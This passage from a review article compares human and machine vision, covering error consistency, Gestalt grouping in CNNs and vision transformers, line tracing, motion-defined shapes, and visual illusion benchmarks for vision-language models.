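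Wolff and colleagues used measurements published in 1979 to calculate this function for images of the benchmark's size seen for 200 milliseconds. The blur that best matched it was about 2.5 pixels wide, the same width that produced the highest κ. When they filtered the images with the function itself, κ was 0.365, practically the same as with ordinary blur.

The match is good evidence that some of the gap in κ came from a difference in input. The participants had to classify a coarse impression, while the models had every pixel. People can make out finer detail with more time, so the same blur might not bring a model's errors closer to those of someone who studies a picture for several seconds, as a human content reviewer can. Wolff and colleagues did not test longer viewing, partly because people would then make too few errors for κ to be reliable.

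### What shared errors reveal about seeing

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced κ to find out whether two observers use the same strategy. They treat shared errors as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that they do. Two sorting programs can work in different ways and always return the same list. Similarly, two vision systems could fail on the same images for different reasons.

One reason a model and a person can make errors on the same images is that some images are hard for almost any observer, for example because the object is tiny or half hidden. Xu and colleagues suggest that people's errors under mild distortion fall mainly on pictures that were already ambiguous. This may be why CNNs scored well on moderately hard images even though they depend more on small details than people do. When a picture's outline and texture are both unclear, a network that uses texture and a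 person who uses outline will both fail.

A low κ is also ambiguous, because it is evidence of different strategies only if the two observers have similar accuracy and receive similar information. The CLIP model's κ rose by a third when its input was blurred, even though its weights, and therefore the way it processes a picture, had not changed.

κ does respond to how models work and what they have learned. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues found that ResNet-50's errors resembled those of a ViT more than those of BagNet-9, which can't relate distant parts of an image. They also found that two copies of the same network made less similar errors when one had trained on ImageNet and the other on repainted pictures than two different networks did after the same training. But κ can't identify the cue behind a shared error, so even a human-level score on this benchmark would not show that a model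 uses configural shape.

Error consistency (κ) is easier to interpret when the images test a single ability. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) uses κ on images that test perceptual grouping, comparing each model's errors with the share of ten people who got the same image right.

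## Perceptual grouping: how separate elements become one thing

Seeing an object begins with perceptual grouping, which means seeing which parts of an image belong together. A driver can steer around an obstacle without knowing what it is, but has to see it as one thing, separate from the road. Tests of grouping often use dots, lines and meaningless shapes, so that a model can't succeed by recognizing a familiar detail such as a beak.

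### The Gestalt principles

Gestalt psychologists began to describe how people group elements in the early twentieth century. Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, put the number of proposed grouping laws at more than a hundred. Most tests of vision models concern six principles:

- Proximity: people group elements that are close together. A row of squares with one wide gap looks like two groups.
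- Similarity: people group elements that look alike. In a chart with red and blue points scattered over the same area, the red points form one set.
- Continuity: people group elements that lie on a smooth line. Where two curves cross, each seems to carry on in its own direction.
- Closure: people complete a figure that has gaps. Three corners with the sides missing look like a triangle.
- Common fate: people group elements that move together. A square of random dots on a background of random dots is invisible until it starts to move.
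- Figure-ground assignment: people see one side of a contour as the object and the other as background. They tend to choose a region that the other surrounds, or one that is convex, meaning that it bulges outwards.

### Closure and proximity in convolutional networks

Early Gestalt psychologists regarded the principles as mostly inborn. In *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019) tested whether experience with photographs could be enough to produce one of them, closure. They showed Inception, a CNN from Google, a complete triangle, three corners aligned to suggest a triangle, and three corners that pointed in unrelated directions. The network's internal response to the complete triangle was closer to its response to the aligned corners than to the disordered ones. The effect grew with the length of the visible edges, as it does in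 people. Networks of the same design trained on random noise or on photographs with shuffled pixels showed no closure. An untrained network showed a weak effect, so the design contributes a little.

Other researchers got less clear results. Ehrensperger, Stabinger and Rodríguez Sánchez (2019), in *Evaluating CNNs on the Gestalt Principle of Closure*, trained AlexNet and GoogLeNet to tell valid from invalid Kanizsa triangles, an illusion in which people see sides that aren't drawn. The task was very hard for the networks, but they seemed to adapt to it. *Investigating the Gestalt Principle of Closure in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) describes an earlier study in which closure held until about 30% of the figure was missing. Nicholas Baker's group reported in 2018 that AlexNet could tell fat from thin rectangles by their corners alone, but that noise along the missing sides didn't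 change its answers. The group took this to mean that CNNs don't perceive the missing contours. Kim, Reif and colleagues replied that a completed contour should appear in a network's internal responses and need not correspond to particular pixels. The two groups measured different things, so both findings can be true.

Biscione and Bowers tested 16 networks on several grouping principles. They began with two pictures that differed only in the location of a single dot, then added a second dot at the same place in both. The new dot alone doesn't distinguish the pictures, but it can form a close pair in one and a distant pair in the other, which helps people tell them apart faster. The CNNs' responses to the two pictures also became more different. This happened for proximity, the angle of the pair, and three dots in a line, but only in the output layer. Most networks showed a human-like effect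 for only a few sets of figures made of line segments. ViTs and self-supervised networks resembled people even less than the CNNs did.

Biscione and Bowers concluded that the networks' perception differs fundamentally from people's, because psychologists generally assume that people group elements before they recognize an object. If grouping appears only in the output layer, it can't have helped the network recognize anything.

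### Vision transformers that fill in gaps

Later studies found clearer grouping in masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden patches of photographs. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, examined the internal responses of a ViT trained this way. The responses were similar at the dots of a dotted curve and at the blank spots between them, which fits continuity. Squares in the same cluster also produced similar responses. Where a convex and a concave region shared an edge, the model represented the convex one as the figure. Most of this evidence consists of selected pictures, but the researchers also compared responses to objects and backgrounds across 1,495 photographs. After the same kind of training, a ConvNeXt, which is a CNN, separated the two as clearly as the ViT did, so this ability doesn't require self-attention.

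The group then tested sensitivity to overall layout with an odd-one-out task. Each trial showed a photograph and two synthetic images with the same local patterns in a scrambled layout. Most networks trained on labels picked out the photograph less often than the 32 human participants did. Masked autoencoders and CLIP did better, and some scored higher than the participants. Further training on ImageNet labels substantially lowered the masked autoencoders' scores. However, the odd image was always the photograph, so a model might have relied on traces of the synthesis instead of the layout.

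*Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that distant elements affect what a model fills in. The researchers hid one dot in a symmetrical pattern and moved its mirror partner by up to 12 pixels. The dot that the masked autoencoder filled in shifted with the partner, although nothing near the gap had changed. The model filled in a fainter dot when the rest of the pattern was no longer symmetrical.

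One copy of the model continued training on 100,000 photographs, and another on distorted versions that kept texture and some coarse form but broke up the objects. When both then completed figures with missing sides, the copy trained on photographs scored 0.52 and the other 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match with the expected contour. When part of a cross was hidden, the first copy tended to restore an arm to match the opposite one, while the second continued the nearest straight edge. Since the copies started out identical, the difference must come from the later training, though each kind of training was run only once. Both copies already tended to complete figures before this training, so the experiment doesn't show how that tendency first arises.

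### Which side of the edge is the object

BEiT, a ViT from Microsoft, learns to predict hidden patches as codes from a fixed visual set, which makes its predictions easy to trace. In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) showed it 10,000 darts, four-sided shapes with a notch like an arrowhead's, and hid the notch. BEiT usually filled in the notch to make a triangle, which is convex, rather than restoring the dart.

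To find out where the choice arises, Arnold and Gröbner calculated how far each part of the network pushed the prediction towards the triangle or the notch. The running total stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and moved towards the triangle only at the end. One attention head in the first layer pushed weakly but consistently towards the triangle, and a head in a later layer towards the notch. When they reduced the first-layer head's output to 30%, BEiT restored the notch.

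A single head can therefore change the model's decision for these shapes. It is uncertain whether the head controls figure-ground assignment more generally, because the experiment covered one model and one family of shapes, and the researchers tried several heads at many strengths. They note that a preference for convex shapes could be harmful in medical imaging, where a notch may be the sign of disease. A model that completes shapes as people do could complete them wrongly for that task.

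*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests 25 vision transformers. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal responses to label patches of photographs as object or background. They then replaced the textures in the photographs with random ones. For several models, the classifier remained just as accurate, so their figure-ground information depends on shape. Accuracy fell more for most models trained to recognize objects from labels.

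Tests with artificial images showed which aspects of shape matter. The classifiers were often nearly perfect at choosing a surrounded region, and most also favoured convex regions. Results for stripes with parallel edges were unclear, because simple rules based on size or position did about as well. Unlike people, the models had no clear preference for symmetrical regions. The information was strongest in the middle layers, the same layers that DINOv2 needed most for object anagrams.

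According to *I Walk the Line* (2026), some attention heads in ViTs also track the continuity of lines across patch borders, and these heads often contribute to the internal signal that two patches belong to the same object.

### Forty-five models and four tasks

A VLM may not report a grouping even when its encoder represents it. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Sudhanva Athreya and Sai Malladi compared published human data with results from 15 encoders and classifiers, seven open VLMs and 23 commercial models. The models named black silhouettes, counted the colours in a scatterplot, and chose the odd one out among three coloured chart marks and among three objects.

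Thirty-four of the 45 models named silhouettes more accurately than the ten people in the data, who averaged 72%. Only four of those 34 also reached the human-to-human ceiling on κ, which measures whether two observers fail on the same images. They were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows some of the scores, and its last two columns give how often a model chose the same odd one out as people.

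| Observer | Silhouettes named | κ with people | Odd colour | Odd object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 | – | 86.3% |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 73.8% | 0.315 | 51.7% | 42.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (2021) | 75.0% | 0.453 | 50.8% | 49.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B (2023) | 80.0% | 0.441 | 70.0% | 43.2% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (2023) | 83.8% | 0.365 | 51.7% | 45.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (open VLM, 2023) | 70.0% | 0.452 | 35.0% | 32.2% |
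| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 76.2% | 0.510 | 73.5% | 56.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 77.5% | 0.589 | 54.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 78.7% | 0.389 | 53.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 82.1% | 0.478 | 72.5% | 51.4% |

Above-human accuracy limits how high κ can be, but this limit probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall. For SigLIP, the limit is about 0.66, well above the model's actual κ of 0.365. The small size of the silhouette test is a bigger problem. It had only 80 images, far fewer than the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend, so the drop from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 may be partly chance.

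Models that did well on one task often did not on another, and correlations between the model rankings on different tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. Among the encoders, DINOv2 agreed best with people on colours but was average on objects, while CLIP was the reverse. People lose track of separate colours in a chart when it has between six and twelve of them, and no group of models showed the same limit.

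Athreya and Malladi conclude that human-like grouping is specific to the task, but their tasks differ so much that weak correlations between them are unsurprising. Choosing the odd object depends on knowing what the objects are. The silhouette task is meant to represent closure, but it uses solid shapes with complete outlines, so a model has no gap to close and can use local contours such as the outline of an ear. The results are better evidence about recognizing shapes and judging similarity than about joining separate elements.

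### Pictures made of scattered pieces

*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has 2,813 images, in twelve families, in which the viewer has to assemble the object. It also includes ordinary animal photographs for comparison. Eleven VLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, recognized 78.4% of the ordinary animals but averaged 18.7% across the twelve families. GLM-5V-Turbo did best, with 29.7%. Seven people averaged 66.4% on a sample.

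The average conceals very different results for different kinds of images:

| What the viewer has to find | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Animal in sparse black-and-white contours | 71.4% | 88.2% (GLM-5V-Turbo) |
| Animal made of typed characters | 68.6% | 47.4% (GPT-4o) |
| Figure in a field of coloured dots | 65.7% | 46.6% (GPT-5.1) |
| Word hidden in a scene | 82.9% | 8.4% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
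| Animal hidden in a scene | 80.0% | 5.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Every model recognized more than half of the sparse contours, and six did better on them than on ordinary photographs. GLM-5V-Turbo, which did best on the contours and overall, recognized none of the animals made of typed characters. The rankings for different families had an average correlation of only 0.16.

Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.1 averaged 22.3% and its successor GPT-5.5 averaged 15.6%, mostly because recognition of the typed animals fell from 44.6% to 0.9%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about three points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash, with large gains in some families and large losses in others.

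The overall gap exaggerates the difference in grouping. The researchers discarded images that people couldn't recognize, but did no similar check for models. Several families also test other abilities, such as reading Chinese idioms or identifying people in abstract portraits. People answered specific questions, while the models described each picture in detail after a hint about the type of target. Still, when three models answered the same 60 questions as two of the people, the models scored 18% to 30% and the people scored 67%.

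### Following one line among others

Path following tests continuity more directly, because a viewer following a line through a crossing has to choose the smooth continuation over the other branches. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) was an early test in which models had to find where a wire on a circuit board led. When all the wires had the same colour, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right only 27% of the time.

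*TraversalBench* (Petrova, Chen and Soljačić, 2026) shows models a single line that bends at coloured markers and may cross itself up to twelve times. The model is told the starting marker and has to list the others in order. The table shows how often models got the whole list right and what share of the markers they put in the right position, across 6,192 images.

| Model | Whole path | Markers |
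|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (low reasoning) | 82.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 24.5% | 62.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.8% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 8.2% | 41.9% |

Crossings reduced accuracy the most. Accuracy was fairly steady up to the first crossing and dropped sharply there. Stray lines near the path reduced it less at any one point, but their effect added up. On a set of hard paths, GPT-5.4 Pro, which reasons at length, got 57.5% right, compared with 47.3% for GPT-5.4. Pro answered only 60% of them, but 95% of those answers were correct. Petrova and colleagues report no human score.

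Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* that models still made errors tracing a line when other lines ran nearby without crossing it. On circuit boards with no crossing wires, Gemini 3 Flash traced 76.7% of wires correctly, GPT-5.4 51.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 12.5%. Jumps to a neighbouring wire made up 40% to 54% of the errors.

The researchers then used a single spiral and wound it more tightly without making it longer. People's accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.6%, while GPT-5.4's fell from 94.7% to 20.3%, Gemini 3 Flash's from 96.0% to 48.3%, and Kimi K3's from 91.3% to 8.7%. Doubling the image resolution didn't substantially improve the results. So the best models can follow a line, but they lose it much more easily than people do when another part of the picture looks like a plausible continuation.

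### Shapes that exist only in motion

Common fate produces the largest gap between people and models. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) introduced SpookyBench, a set of videos in which every frame looks like random black and white specks. In most of the videos, the specks inside a hidden word or object drift one way and those around it drift the other way. The shape appears as soon as the video plays and vanishes when it stops.

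Six people watched all 451 videos and identified the content 98% of the time. All the models scored 0%, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B. The last two, both from 2025, were the newest tested, so the result may not hold for models from 2026.

People also fail if they see too few frames. Their accuracy was about 95% at 20 or 30 frames per second, 59% at 10 and zero at one. Four models that Upadhyay and colleagues tested scored zero at all the rates tested, from 1 to 30 frames per second. Video models often work from a small sample of frames, but that doesn't seem to explain their failure here.

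A program can recover such groups if it represents motion explicitly. *GenMatter* (2026) describes a model that groups moving dots into particles and particles into larger clusters, and reports that the model accounts for how people judge which dots belong to the same object. The output of FlowSAM, an existing system that also separates objects by motion, had almost no correlation with people's judgements on the same displays.

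### Encoder, language model or unfamiliar task

A VLM may fail a grouping test because its encoder doesn't represent the grouping or because its language model doesn't use what the encoder represents. It may also fail because the task is so unlike anything in training that the model doesn't apply an ability it has. The likely cause differs from test to test.

On SpookyBench, the models seem to fail before visual information reaches the language model. Upadhyay and colleagues used a standard program to calculate where the direction of motion changed, and drew these boundaries onto the frames. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 0% to 59%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's to 52%, so both could name many of the shapes when a still image showed them. Unfamiliarity is a less likely cause, because two open models still scored zero after training on 400 SpookyBench videos. Upadhyay and colleagues blame the models' architecture,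 but failing to learn from so few videos doesn't prove that the architecture can't learn the task.

For path following, the encoder is at least part of the problem. Hong and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal responses of Qwen3-VL-8B at the patch containing one dot. The classifiers could always recover that dot's colour. They recovered the colour of the next dot along the line 57% of the time when the line was alone, 48% with one other line beside it and 37% with two. The model's own accuracy in those three cases was 100%, 98% and 28%. Since it traced a lone line perfectly, it must also have used information from other patches. Larger encoders from the same families were hardly better.

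Models could describe a correct procedure for tracing a spiral, but following those instructions hardly helped them, so misunderstanding the task isn't the main problem. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the tightest spirals by 55.5 points, although most other models gained little. Hong and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 often worked out the order of the dots by dividing the spiral into rings. Its success is therefore stronger evidence that it located the dots than that it saw the line as continuous.

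The odd-one-out tasks suggest that VLMs lose information in the language model. None of the seven open VLMs did better than guessing on objects, whereas encoders like the ones inside them did. But the comparison favours the encoders. They received each object as a separate picture, while the VLMs had to compare numbered pictures in one image. Several small VLMs gave the same number almost every time, which may mean they couldn't handle the format.

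The cause is least clear for hidden pictures. When an animal was hidden in a scene, models described the style of the scene correctly more than 90% of the time but almost never mentioned the animal. They may have reported only the most obvious content, so for four of the image families, Pu and colleagues also named a target and asked models to select every picture that contained it. Three models got 21% of these puzzles completely right, compared with 66% for people, so naming the target doesn't close the gap. The study did not examine the encoders, so it is unclear whether the hidden animal was missing from the encoding or present but unused.

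## Illusions: seeing, remembering and reporting

In most of the tests so far, people gave the correct answer, but with illusions they agree on a wrong one. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in fins. The line whose fins spread outwards looks longer than the line whose fins fold back over it. A model that perceives the picture as people do should make the same mistake.

### How a picture looks and what is there

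An illusion is a perception that differs from what can be measured and persists even when the viewer knows the facts. Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the example of two identical grey squares, one on a white background and one on black. A light meter gives the same reading for both, but the square on white looks darker. A second look corrects an ordinary mistake, such as a misread number, but the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal after the viewer measures them and finds they are the same length.

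Every illusion therefore has two correct descriptions, one of the features the image has and one of the features it seems to have. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) call these the actual and apparent features in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*. The question "Which line is longer?" could be about either.

The parts of a picture that cause an illusion, such as the fins, are called inducers. Illusion susceptibility is how far the inducers shift an observer's judgement in the direction that people report. Giving the illusory answer shows susceptibility only if the answer depends on the inducers.

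### Illusions in convolutional networks

Some very simple CNNs are susceptible to brightness illusions. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018) trained three networks, each with a single hidden layer, on photographs: one to remove noise, one to remove blur and one to correct the colour of the lighting. The networks output images, so the researchers could check whether two identical greys came out different. Of five classic brightness illusions, the noise and blur networks each reproduced four, and the lighting network reproduced three. In one illusion, two of the networks shifted the greys in the opposite direction to the shift people see.

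In the 2019 study, small networks shifted brightness in the same direction as people's perception in about 80% of cases. A 17-layer network trained to remove noise hardly changed the images and failed to reproduce three of the five illusions. In a simulated colour-matching experiment, the networks' illusions also differed quantitatively from people's. Gomez-Villa and colleagues concluded that simple illusions may arise in any system that does basic visual tasks on natural images, but warned against treating CNNs as models of human vision.

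Other groups found similar effects in networks with different training. *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction* (Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues, 2018) reports that a network trained to predict the next frames of a video reproduced the motion that people see in the "rotating snakes", a still pattern of coloured rings. *ImageNet-trained deep neural networks exhibit illusion-like response to the Scintillating grid* (Sun and Dekel, 2021) examines a grid whose white disks seem partly black to people. In two ImageNet classifiers, the internal response to white disks was closer to the response to black disks than to that for grey ones, which rarely happened with control images.

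*MindSet* (2024), a toolbox of psychological tests for networks, includes a procedure for the Müller-Lyer illusion. Researchers train a simple decoder to read a line's length from the network's internal responses, using pictures with the fins scattered away from the line. They then test the decoder on pictures with the fins attached. If the network is susceptible to the illusion, the decoder overestimates lines with outward fins and underestimates lines with inward ones, and the error grows as the angle of the fins gets sharper.

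None of these networks had learned from text, so their responses can't have come from descriptions of illusions. That possibility is hard to rule out for VLMs.

### Three routes to one answer

VLMs' training text includes many explanations of the famous illusions. If a VLM answers that the top Müller-Lyer line looks longer, the fins may have shifted its estimate of the line's length. It may instead have recognized the figure and recalled the usual answer. Or it may have learned how people generally describe such arrangements and applied that to a drawing it had never encountered.

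Researchers use four kinds of control to separate these routes:

- New drawings, with different colours, sizes and layouts, prevent a model from matching a memorized picture.
- Reversed inducers, such as fins swapped between the two lines, move the illusion to the other side. A fixed answer is then right only half the time.
- Removed inducers abolish the effect. If a model still gives the illusory answer, something else must have caused it.
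- Real differences make the textbook answer false. The fins stay, but one line really is longer.

### Seeing illusions where there are none

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) made near copies of ten well-known illusions with the illusion removed, such as Müller-Lyer arrows of plainly different lengths, or an ordinary duck in place of the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. Of the eight VLMs he tested in December 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini recognized the real illusions best, but they also treated most of the copies as illusions. When the prompt began by calling the picture a visual illusion, they treated nearly all the copies as illusions. They also reported illusions in some of the plain control images.

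Ullman argues that such errors cast doubt on the models' human-like answers to the real illusions, which may come from matching the picture to similar ones in the training data. The study was small, though, and he judged the free-form answers himself and tested no people.

Shinozaki and colleagues tested people as well as models, and asked about actual and apparent features separately. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of the genuine illusions, compared with 62.5% for people. For fake versions of the illusions it had got right, it answered both correctly only 14% of the time. In 81% of cases it was right about the apparent features but wrong about the actual ones, usually because it said that two different things were the same. Claude 3.5 answered both questions correctly for none of its fake versions, while the most common human answer was correct for every one.

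Recall explains GPT-4o's errors better than Claude's. When the researchers removed the inducers from the fake versions, GPT-4o's score rose from 14% to 52%, so the resemblance to a famous figure had caused many of its errors. Claude's score rose only from 0% to 12%, possibly because it tended to call any two similar shapes equal.

### Perception against recall

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, extended this approach with VI-Probe, a program that generates variations of 27 classic illusions. Each illusion has an original version, in which the things compared are equal, and altered versions, in which they differ. Both kinds also exist without the inducers, as controls. They tested 15 VLMs from 2025 and asked each question in two opposite forms, such as whether two lines were the same and whether they were different. A model got credit only if it answered both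 correctly.

They then compared the drop in accuracy on the illusions with the drop on the controls:

$$R = \frac{\left|\text{Acc}_{\text{original illusion}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{altered illusion}}\right|}{\left|\text{Acc}_{\text{original control}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{altered control}}\right|}$$

For GPT-5, the drops were 87.3 and 44.3 points, so $R$ was 1.97.

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control | R |
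|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% | 0.13 |

GPT-5 nearly always gave the textbook answer, even when it was false. It could often detect the difference once the inducers were removed, so poor perception alone doesn't explain the errors. Sun and colleagues conclude that memory overrides vision in GPT-5, that the two compete in Claude Opus 4.1, and that the smaller Qwen models have trouble processing the picture itself.

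The results could also come from a bias towards answering "same". That is the right answer for originals and the wrong one for altered versions, so a model that always gave it would score 100% on the originals and 0% on the altered versions. GPT-5 also tended to answer "same" on the controls, where there was no famous figure to recall. Telling it to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its accuracy on altered size illusions by 64 points but lowered it on the originals by 84. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a switch from recall to visual analysis, but changing the default answer from "same" to "different" would have much the same effect.

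### Benchmarks that reward the physical truth

*Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced VIA-Bench, a set of 1,004 multiple-choice questions about illusions and about odd pictures such as a hand with six fingers. People averaged 93.3%. Gemini 3 Pro did best of more than 20 models, with 69.2%, followed by OpenAI's o3 with 60.2%.

This gap doesn't measure susceptibility to illusions, because the correct answer is always the physical fact. People scored 100% on motion illusions, presumably because they knew that a still picture doesn't move, even if it seems to. A model can use the same fact to answer correctly without the picture. GPT-4 Turbo, given only the text of the questions, got 88% of the motion illusions right. It also got 61% of the geometric ones right, about twice what guessing would give.

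Prompts to reason step by step did not help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.0% without them and 54.9% with them. On motion illusions, the same instruction raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 79% to 94%, but Hou and colleagues found that the model had reasoned from the fact that pictures are static, not from what the particular picture showed.

Models are less able to answer from memory when shown photographs of real scenes. In *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) collected 650 photographs that mislead people at first sight, for instance when one object hides part of another or a shadow looks like an object. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 61.4% of more than 3,000 questions about them, and GPT-5.5 answered 59.2%, so models from 2026 still often fail to work out what these pictures really show.

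### Twenty-five illusions and eight wordings

Eiji Watanabe, a neuroscientist at Japan's National Institute for Basic Biology, ran the most thorough test of the difference between how a figure looks and how it really is. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) uses 25 illusions of length, size, angle, brightness, colour, illusory contours, motion and depth. Each illusion has a normal, a reversed and a control version, and each version has four drawings with different colours, sizes and positions, for a total of 300 drawings.

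The models received every drawing with eight wordings. For the Müller-Lyer lines, these were:

1. False fact: the line that looks shorter is in fact slightly longer. Even so, which looks longer?
2. Neutral: which line looks longer?
3. Warning: the same question, with advice not to be fooled by appearances.
4. Physical fact: which line is actually longer?
5. Illusion: the neutral question, with the information that the picture is an illusion.
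6. Kind: the same, adding that it is an illusion of length.
7. Name: the same, with the name of the illusion.
8. Truth: the lines are the same length. Even so, which looks longer?

Only the fourth wording is a question about what is there. Watanabe wrote three paraphrases of each wording and repeated every prompt 16 times, for 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers. Watanabe tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 twice each, once with reasoning before the answer ("thinking") off and once with it on, for a total of 460,800 answers.

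The share of illusory answers is a poor measure by itself. A model might prefer the word "top", and "even so" in the last wording invites an answer other than "same". For the 13 illusions with two sides to compare, Watanabe therefore calculated a direction measure from the answers that named a side:

$$D = \frac{n_{\text{ill}}}{n_{\text{ill}} + n_{\text{other}}}$$

$n_{\text{ill}}$ counts the answers that name the side people would choose, and $n_{\text{other}}$ counts those that name the opposite side. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to normal Müller-Lyer drawings, in which the top line should look longer. It answers "top" 70 times, "bottom" 10 times and "same" 20 times. In the reversed drawings, the bottom line should look longer, and the model answers "bottom" 50 times, "top" 30 times and "same" 20 times. So $n_{\text{ill}}$ is 70 + 50 = 120, $n_{\text{other}}$ is 10 + 30 = 40, and $D$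 is 120/160 = 0.75. A model that always answered "top" would get 100 of each, and a $D$ of 0.5. $D$ can approach 1 only if the model's answers switch sides when the inducers do.

The other 12 illusions use yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pattern seems to move. For these, Watanabe subtracted the share of illusory answers on the controls from the share on the illusions. The table gives the main results. An illusion counts as stimulus-driven if its measure was reliably higher than expected if the inducers had no effect.

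| Model | Illusory answers, asked for the fact | Illusory answers, told the truth and asked how it looks | D, told the truth | Stimulus-driven illusions, told the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

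Sonnet almost never gave the illusory answer when asked for the physical fact, and Haiku rarely did when it could think. Both usually gave it when asked how the picture looked, even after the prompt had stated the truth. The warning reduced these answers, but telling the models that the picture was an illusion, or naming the illusion, did not. Haiku without thinking shows why $D$ is needed, because it gave the illusory answer 71% of the time even though its choice of side was close to chance.

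Results varied widely between illusions. With thinking on, and after being told the truth, Sonnet had a $D$ of 1.00 for the Müller-Lyer lines and for circles surrounded by larger or smaller ones. Its $D$ was 0.46 for the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer to people.

The false statement tested whether the models merely followed the prompt. On control images, Sonnet mostly did. When it named a side, it chose the one the prompt had falsely called larger 84% of the time. On the illusions, the answers contradicted the false statement and followed the inducers, with a $D$ between 0.81 and 0.87.

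### A triangle that people would not see

The Kanizsa triangle consists of three black disks, each with a wedge cut out. People see an illusory triangle when the wedges face one another, but not in Watanabe's control, where the wedges face outwards. The models reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of their answers to the control. With the neutral wording, Sonnet with thinking reported a triangle 45 percentage points more often for the control than for the illusion.

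A model that responded to the inducers would do the reverse. It probably recognized the figure from its three notched disks and gave the usual answer. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' reasoning named the illusion and its typical answer before the models replied. (There is also a more literal possibility. The disks sit at the corners of a triangle, and a model might mean no more than that.)

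Watanabe found the same pattern in two motion illusions and in the Fraser spiral, a set of circles that looks like a spiral. The models reported motion or a spiral in 94% to 100% of their answers to controls that don't produce the effect in people. Without the controls, their answers to the illusions would have counted as strong evidence of human-like illusions.

The rotating snakes illusion gave a mixed result. At least 92% of the models' answers described the control pattern as rotating, though people don't see it move. But the direction in which people see the illusion rotate depends on the order of its light and dark segments, and Sonnet with thinking gave the right direction almost every time ($D$ = 0.99 with the neutral wording). Without thinking, Sonnet was much less reliable ($D$ = 0.61), and Haiku was at chance.

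### An illusion the models could not name

A model is less likely to be answering from memory if the illusion is obscure. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) used a picture with a short sloping line at the lower left and a column of 11 dots at the right. If extended, the line would hit the top dot. Four VLMs never named the illusion in 80 attempts, although three of them could usually name famous ones.

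The average answer from 131 people was between the fourth and fifth dots from the top, and fewer than 5% chose the first, which was correct. Averages for five VLMs, including GPT-5.5 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were between the fourth and the eighth. The models' errors were in the same direction as people's, as any error would be, because the correct dot was at the end of the column. Someone choosing dots at random would average the sixth. As Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge, the answers would be much better evidence of a shared illusion if the correct dot had been in the middle.

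The researchers also examined the internal processing of one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. A simple classifier using the encoder's output predicted which dot the line pointed to with an average error of about 0.7 dots, while the model's answers were off by 4.2. The encoder had therefore kept the information, and the error arose later. In the middle layers of the language model, "1" briefly became the most probable digit, before the last layers replaced it with numbers around 5. Watanabe and colleagues interpret this as a correct answer being overwritten. But "1" was correct in every trial, so the peak could also reflect a general tendency towards that digit.

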